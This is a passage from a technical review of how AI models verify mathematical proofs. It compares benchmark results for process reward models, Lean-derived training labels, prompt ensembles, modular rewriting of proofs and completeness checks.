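| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
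| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the two under-justified olympiad steps described earlier. But it accepted nearly two-thirds of all faulty steps, so those two examples don't show that it was worse at catching gaps than at catching false statements. Its benchmark scores don't show this either, because the benchmark doesn't record error types.

Several differences from *ProcessBench* could explain the lower scores. The problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the experts required stricter justification. The experts also marked as wrong every step that depended on an earlier mistake, which lowers the step scores of a critic that judges each step on its own.

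Raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120B from lowest to highest increased its step-level F1 as a critic from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so one careful reading works better than many quick ones. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the judgements share.

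Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 on the same solutions, but scored only whether each model correctly accepted or rejected the whole solution. Balanced accuracy was 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.0% for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the PRM's 37.3, because a model can reject a faulty solution for the wrong reason. On the whole-solution measure, Pandit and colleagues found 66.8% for the same PRM and 89.7% for GPT-5. The two groups used different prompts and settings, so the lower scores don't establish that the newer models are worse than GPT-5, but they don't suggest a large improvement either.

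### How does Lean produce labels for ordinary prose?

A trained verifier can help train models that write proofs, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, but training the verifier requires labelled proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues get the labels from a proof checker instead of experts.

1. A model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step has a sentence of ordinary prose and a piece of Lean code that is supposed to carry it out.
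2. Lean runs the code. The writing model never sees the result, because it might then repair its mistakes or give up, and the researchers want to collect those mistakes.
3. A second model reads the theorem, the steps and Lean's messages. If the code ran, this model checks that the prose and the code state the same mathematics. If the code failed, it decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or only in the code, and it gets one attempt to repair faulty code.
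4. If the fault is mathematical, the failing step and all later steps count as incorrect, and the steps before it count as correct.

This produced 10,634 proofs, including the 4,264 incorrect ones discussed earlier. The verifier trains only on the prose and the labels, so it can judge proofs that have no Lean version.

A verifier could have guessed the labels from two features of the data without checking the proofs. Some failing steps contained a phrase that stated the fault, such as "does not follow", so the researchers removed those proofs. Most correct proofs also came from one collection of theorems and most incorrect ones from another, so the researchers repeated examples to balance correct and incorrect proofs within each collection.

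Lean is good at exposing leaps, because a claim with no argument behind it often leaves the code with nothing to run. But Lean also has commands that search for short proofs automatically. If a solver writes "Clearly only 1 works" and the accompanying code makes Lean test both candidates, the code will succeed even though the prose omits the check. The second model should catch the omission, but it is asked whether the two versions agree, not how much the prose explains. These labels are therefore probably less reliable for small omissions in the prose than for claims the writing model couldn't prove at all.

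### What did training on these proofs change?

The main comparison uses three copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One had no further training. The other two each received 500 training updates using the same method, one on PRM800K and the other on the Lean-labelled proofs. The table also gives the range of scores for the four commercial models.

| Benchmark and measure | No further training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels | Commercial models |
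|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| *Hard2Verify*, balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| *ProcessBench*, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |
| *PRMBench*, first error located | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench is the researchers' own test set, made in the same way as their training data. Half of its 200 proofs are correct, so a verifier that accepted every step would score 50. The untrained model scored slightly below that, and it also scored below 50 on *Hard2Verify*, where accepting every step would again score 50. Replies that don't follow the required format count as wrong, so part of the improvement over the untrained model may come from learning the format. The comparison between the two trained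 verifiers is more informative because both had the chance to learn it.

The verifier trained on Lean labels outperformed the one trained on PRM800K on every benchmark except *ProcessBench*, where the disagreement over true but unsupported steps may explain part of the deficit. Its 9.7-point lead on *Hard2Verify* is the most relevant result here, because other models wrote those proofs and human experts labelled them under a strict standard of justification.

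The errors in PRM800K are natural too, so this is not a comparison between planted and natural errors. The two training sets differ in who wrote the solutions, the kind of problem, the source of the labels and the labelling rule. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that they did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they can't say how much of the gain comes from Lean and how much from practice on proofs.

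The researchers trained another copy of the model on problems with known answers. This raised its success rate at solving such problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score on LeanPRM-Bench was 48.3, practically the same as before.

The gain was also small when the verifier had to pick a correct proof from several attempts. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its acceptance was weak evidence that a proof was correct.

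### The proof that stopped at step 19

The unfinished proof mentioned earlier shows what a verifier has to notice when every written step is acceptable. The theorem is about n quadratics f_i(x) = x² + a_i x + b_i with the same discriminant c = a_i² − 4b_i. Given that the sum of any two of them has two distinct real zeros, the task is to prove that the sum of all n does too.

The proof considers two of the coefficients, a_p and a_q, with all the others lying between them. It correctly reaches the inequality

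Σa_i² ≤ (a_p + a_q)(Σa_i) − n a_p a_q.

Step 19 then defines S as the sum of all the a_i, and the proof ends without ever mentioning zeros of the full sum.

One way to finish starts from the fact that the sum of all the quadratics has two distinct real zeros exactly when its discriminant is positive. Since 4b_i = a_i² − c, that condition becomes

S² − nΣa_i² + n²c > 0.

Substituting the inequality above and completing the square in S shows that nΣa_i² − S² is at most n²(a_p − a_q)²/4. Since the sum of f_p and f_q has two distinct zeros, 4c is greater than (a_p − a_q)². Multiplying by n²/4 gives n²c > n²(a_p − a_q)²/4, so the discriminant is positive.

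The missing part is only a few lines long, but the proof needs it to get from the inequality to the zeros. To notice the gap, a verifier has to compare the end of the proof with the theorem.

Only a separate version of the verifier in the table above, trained for longer (1,582 updates on three successive sets of data), flagged the last step. The others, including the four commercial models, accepted all 19 steps. The required format may have contributed. In training, a reply gets no reward if its overall verdict contradicts its step labels, so a verifier can't reject a proof while approving every step. It has to learn to flag a missing ending as an error in the last step.

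The longer-trained verifier also flagged step 5 in the proof about 1,985 numbers, where the proof only sketches an induction. That success is harder to interpret because, as explained earlier, the label on that step is open to question.

These two proofs belong to a group of 26, out of 200, that all four commercial models labelled wrongly in one run. Over three runs, the longer-trained verifier labelled an average of 29.5% of these 26 entirely correctly, compared with 11.5% for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 7.7% for the untrained model. The comparison favours any verifier whose mistakes differ from those of the commercial models, because the group contains only proofs that those models got wrong. Some of the labels also depend on the researchers' conventions.

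The longer-trained verifier is good at spotting unfinished arguments but can evidently still miss algebra errors. It failed on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labelled correctly. One of the 12 had a wrong coefficient in an algebraic identity. Expanding both sides would have exposed the error, and even the verifier trained on PRM800K caught it.

### Prompts that look for missing support

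One can also look for gaps without training a new verifier. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked two frontier models and four smaller open ones to accept or reject olympiad proofs that people had already graded. With ordinary prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted more often than the frontier models did, by an average of 13.3 percentage points. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

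Naik and colleagues found two recurring problems in the smaller models' explanations. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. At other times it invented an argument to fill a gap, then judged the proof as if the solver had written that argument. In one example, gpt-oss-120B supplied the justification missing from an incomplete case analysis instead of reporting the gap.

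The researchers then had the coding assistant Claude Code search for prompts that would prevent such mistakes. They started with 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had identified the error in each one, using a correct solution and a grading guide. Claude Code revised a set of prompts until, for nearly every error, at least one prompt led gpt-oss-120B to find it. Several of the 12 resulting prompts concern missing support.

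- *Justification Gap Finder* asks the model to look for phrases such as "it is clear that", for inductions that the solver mentions but doesn't carry out, and for an argument that supposedly "extends" to another case.
- *Unverified Claim Hunter* asks whether each claim has a justification within the proof. It covers theorems whose conditions the solver never checked, and tells the model not to accept "clearly" as a reason.
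- *Proof Repair* asks the model what it would have to change to make the proof correct. If it can name a specific repair, it must reject the proof.

The last prompt uses a model's tendency to fill gaps to detect them. The model may still fill each gap, but it now has to report it as a fault. A model that followed the instruction literally would reject a solution that many graders would accept, because "Clearly only 1 works" needs the two substitutions added.

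Using all 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120B found nearly all of the 140 errors. Naik and colleagues report three missed errors in one place and five in another. No single prompt did nearly as well, and the strictest, *Extreme Skeptic*, found 108. The prompts worked less well with Qwen3.5-35B, which was not used in the search. It detected errors in 90 of the proofs, and about 85% of those detections matched the error that GPT-5 Mini had identified, so it found roughly 76 of the 140.

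Finding an error with at least one of 12 prompts is much easier than judging proofs reliably, because false alarms aren't counted. Individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so rejecting every proof flagged by any of the 12 would reject at least that share of correct proofs, and probably more.

To reduce the false alarms, Naik and colleagues searched for a second set of prompts and combined the verdicts by vote. The resulting system calls the model 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and seven times with specialised prompts that check, for example, whether each conclusion follows and whether theorems apply. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On ProofBench, one of the three test sets, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Across the tests, the system accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected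 fewer correct ones than a single ordinary prompt did.

Voting worked better here than in the experiment with gpt-oss-20B on *Hard2Verify*, perhaps because each call used a different question. A model that overlooks an unproved lemma may miss it again if given the same prompt, but may catch it if asked about lemmas. However, the studies also differ in other ways, including the models and the measure of success.

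Demanding more scrutiny doesn't always help. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by 27.3% under one of the ordinary prompts, which enforces a strict step-by-step evaluation, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading this way may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one.

### Rewriting a proof so that gaps show

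Barkallah and colleagues' pseudo-formalization method, described earlier, rewrites a proof as self-contained modules before checking it. Each module states, in ordinary language, its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the reasoning isn't circular.

The model checks each module on the assumption that the modules supporting it are correct, and the calibrator then upholds or dismisses each error the model reports. The researchers can repeat the procedure several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error. More runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

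Rewriting a proof into modules exposed a leap in a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but later treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The rewritten version states the correct result as a premise right beside the argument that misuses it, and the model that checked that module caught the mistake.

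The format should also help catch omissions. In the square-root problem, a module would have the premise that x is 1 or −2, the conclusion that only 1 works, and "clearly" as its entire argument. The proof that stopped at step 19 would need a module whose conclusion is the theorem, but the text has no argument to put in it. However, the rewriting model may supply the missing argument, as the critics did in the experiments on prompts. To guard against unfaithful rewrites, Barkallah and colleagues can have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences.

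They compared the method with asking the same model to check the original proof directly.

| Test | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | about 90% of faulty steps with either method | 28% fewer wrongly flagged steps per proof with pseudo-formalization |
| 100 research papers with 109 known errors, GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | more with pseudo-formalization, though both methods missed roughly 40% | fewer with pseudo-formalization, but several unmatched flags per paper |
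| 16 attempts at research problems with 24 known errors, GPT-5.5, one run | 66% with pseudo-formalization, 54% without | about a quarter of flags matched no known error with either method |

On *Hard2Verify*, the gain therefore came from raising fewer false alarms, not from finding more faulty steps. The figures for the research papers are based on corrections that the papers' authors had announced. Some flags that match no announced correction could be real errors, so the true number of false alarms may be lower.

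The last test has the most detailed labels, because referees described what was wrong and a verifier had to give the right reason. It is also very small. The difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors, and only three of the 16 proofs were correct, which is too few to show how often the method would reject a correct proof.

For this test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check for misread problems. Before looking for errors, the model compares the assigned problem with the statement the proof sets out to establish. With pseudo-formalization, it needs to read only the module that states the main theorem. The check could catch a solver who proves the result only for finite-dimensional subspaces and says so in the theorem, but it would not catch one who copies the theorem correctly and then assumes finite dimension in the argument. The researchers used the check with both methods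 and report no separate figures for it.

On *Hard2Verify*, having the model judge each original step, either in isolation or with the full solution as context, gave a worse balance of errors found and false alarms than the full method. The modules may work better because they gather what a claim depends on, which can be scattered over many steps.

### Listing what a complete answer requires

The methods described so far start from the written proof. Zou and colleagues also start from the problem, so their list of claims to check can include requirements that the solution never mentions, such as finding *all* the roots.

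One call to a model lists the claims, and another checks them in order. For calculations, the model can use programs that solve equations, test constraints or enumerate cases. When a claim fails, the checking stops, a model summarises the evidence, and another call redoes the solution from that point. The process allows up to three rounds of correction.

The researchers tested four models on 170 competition problems, for 680 attempts in total. The new method raised accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%. The best alternative they tested, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, reached 50.3%. The new method corrected 152 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong, fewer than 2% of the roughly 287 that were right at the start.

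That is not quite a false-alarm rate, because the method could object to a correct solution, revise it and still reach the same answer. With one of the models, the method also used about two and a half times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the best alternative.

Zou and colleagues report no test in which they removed only the completeness claims. Since the method also finds ordinary errors and can use exact calculation, we can't tell how many of the repairs came from noticing a missing case. The method does produce more correct answers, but the test compared final answers, so a solution that says "clearly" where it should give a reason would count as a full success. The results therefore don't show that the method recognises unjustified answers.

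Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) needed to recognise that kind of solution in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They compare the quality of models' proofs, for example how concise they are, and a proof can look concise because it leaves out the hard part. They therefore compare only solutions that gpt-oss-120B judges to have the right final answer and to be complete, meaning that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

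To test these checks, they had GPT-5.4 judge 200 randomly chosen solutions as full proofs. Checking only the final answer gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 on 73% of them. A solution with a wrong answer can't be a correct proof, so in nearly all of the 54 disagreements, GPT-5.4 must have rejected the reasoning behind a right answer. Adding the completeness check reduced the disagreements to 17.

The researchers inspected those 17 by hand and sided with their own checker in only four.

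| Outcome for the disputed solutions | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker accepted a solution with an important step missing | 10 |
| The checker rejected a valid argument that reused the same pattern several times | 2 |
| The checker rejected a solution that had to make sense of a badly worded problem | 1 |
| The checker was right and GPT-5.4 was wrong | 4 |

The completeness check rejected most of the solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, between 40 and 44 of the 54. When it erred, it was usually too lenient about an omission. In most of the ten cases, the solution used a technique that could plausibly have led to a correct proof. Petrov and colleagues find this reassuring because they are comparing styles of proof. But for anyone deciding whether to accept a proof, a plausible technique with an important step missing is among the hardest cases and the most important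 to catch.

The researchers estimated the checker's accuracy at 93.5% after inspecting only the solutions on which the two models disagreed. If both models overlooked the same missing step, the solution counts as correctly judged, so the true accuracy may be lower.

They also tried OPC-R1-8B, a smaller model trained to judge proofs, which judged 71.5% of the same solutions correctly. They attribute its low score to harder problems and to stronger solvers, whose mistakes are harder to find. The comparison also favours their own checker, because it had the correct final answers and because the researchers assumed its verdict was correct whenever it agreed with GPT-5.4.
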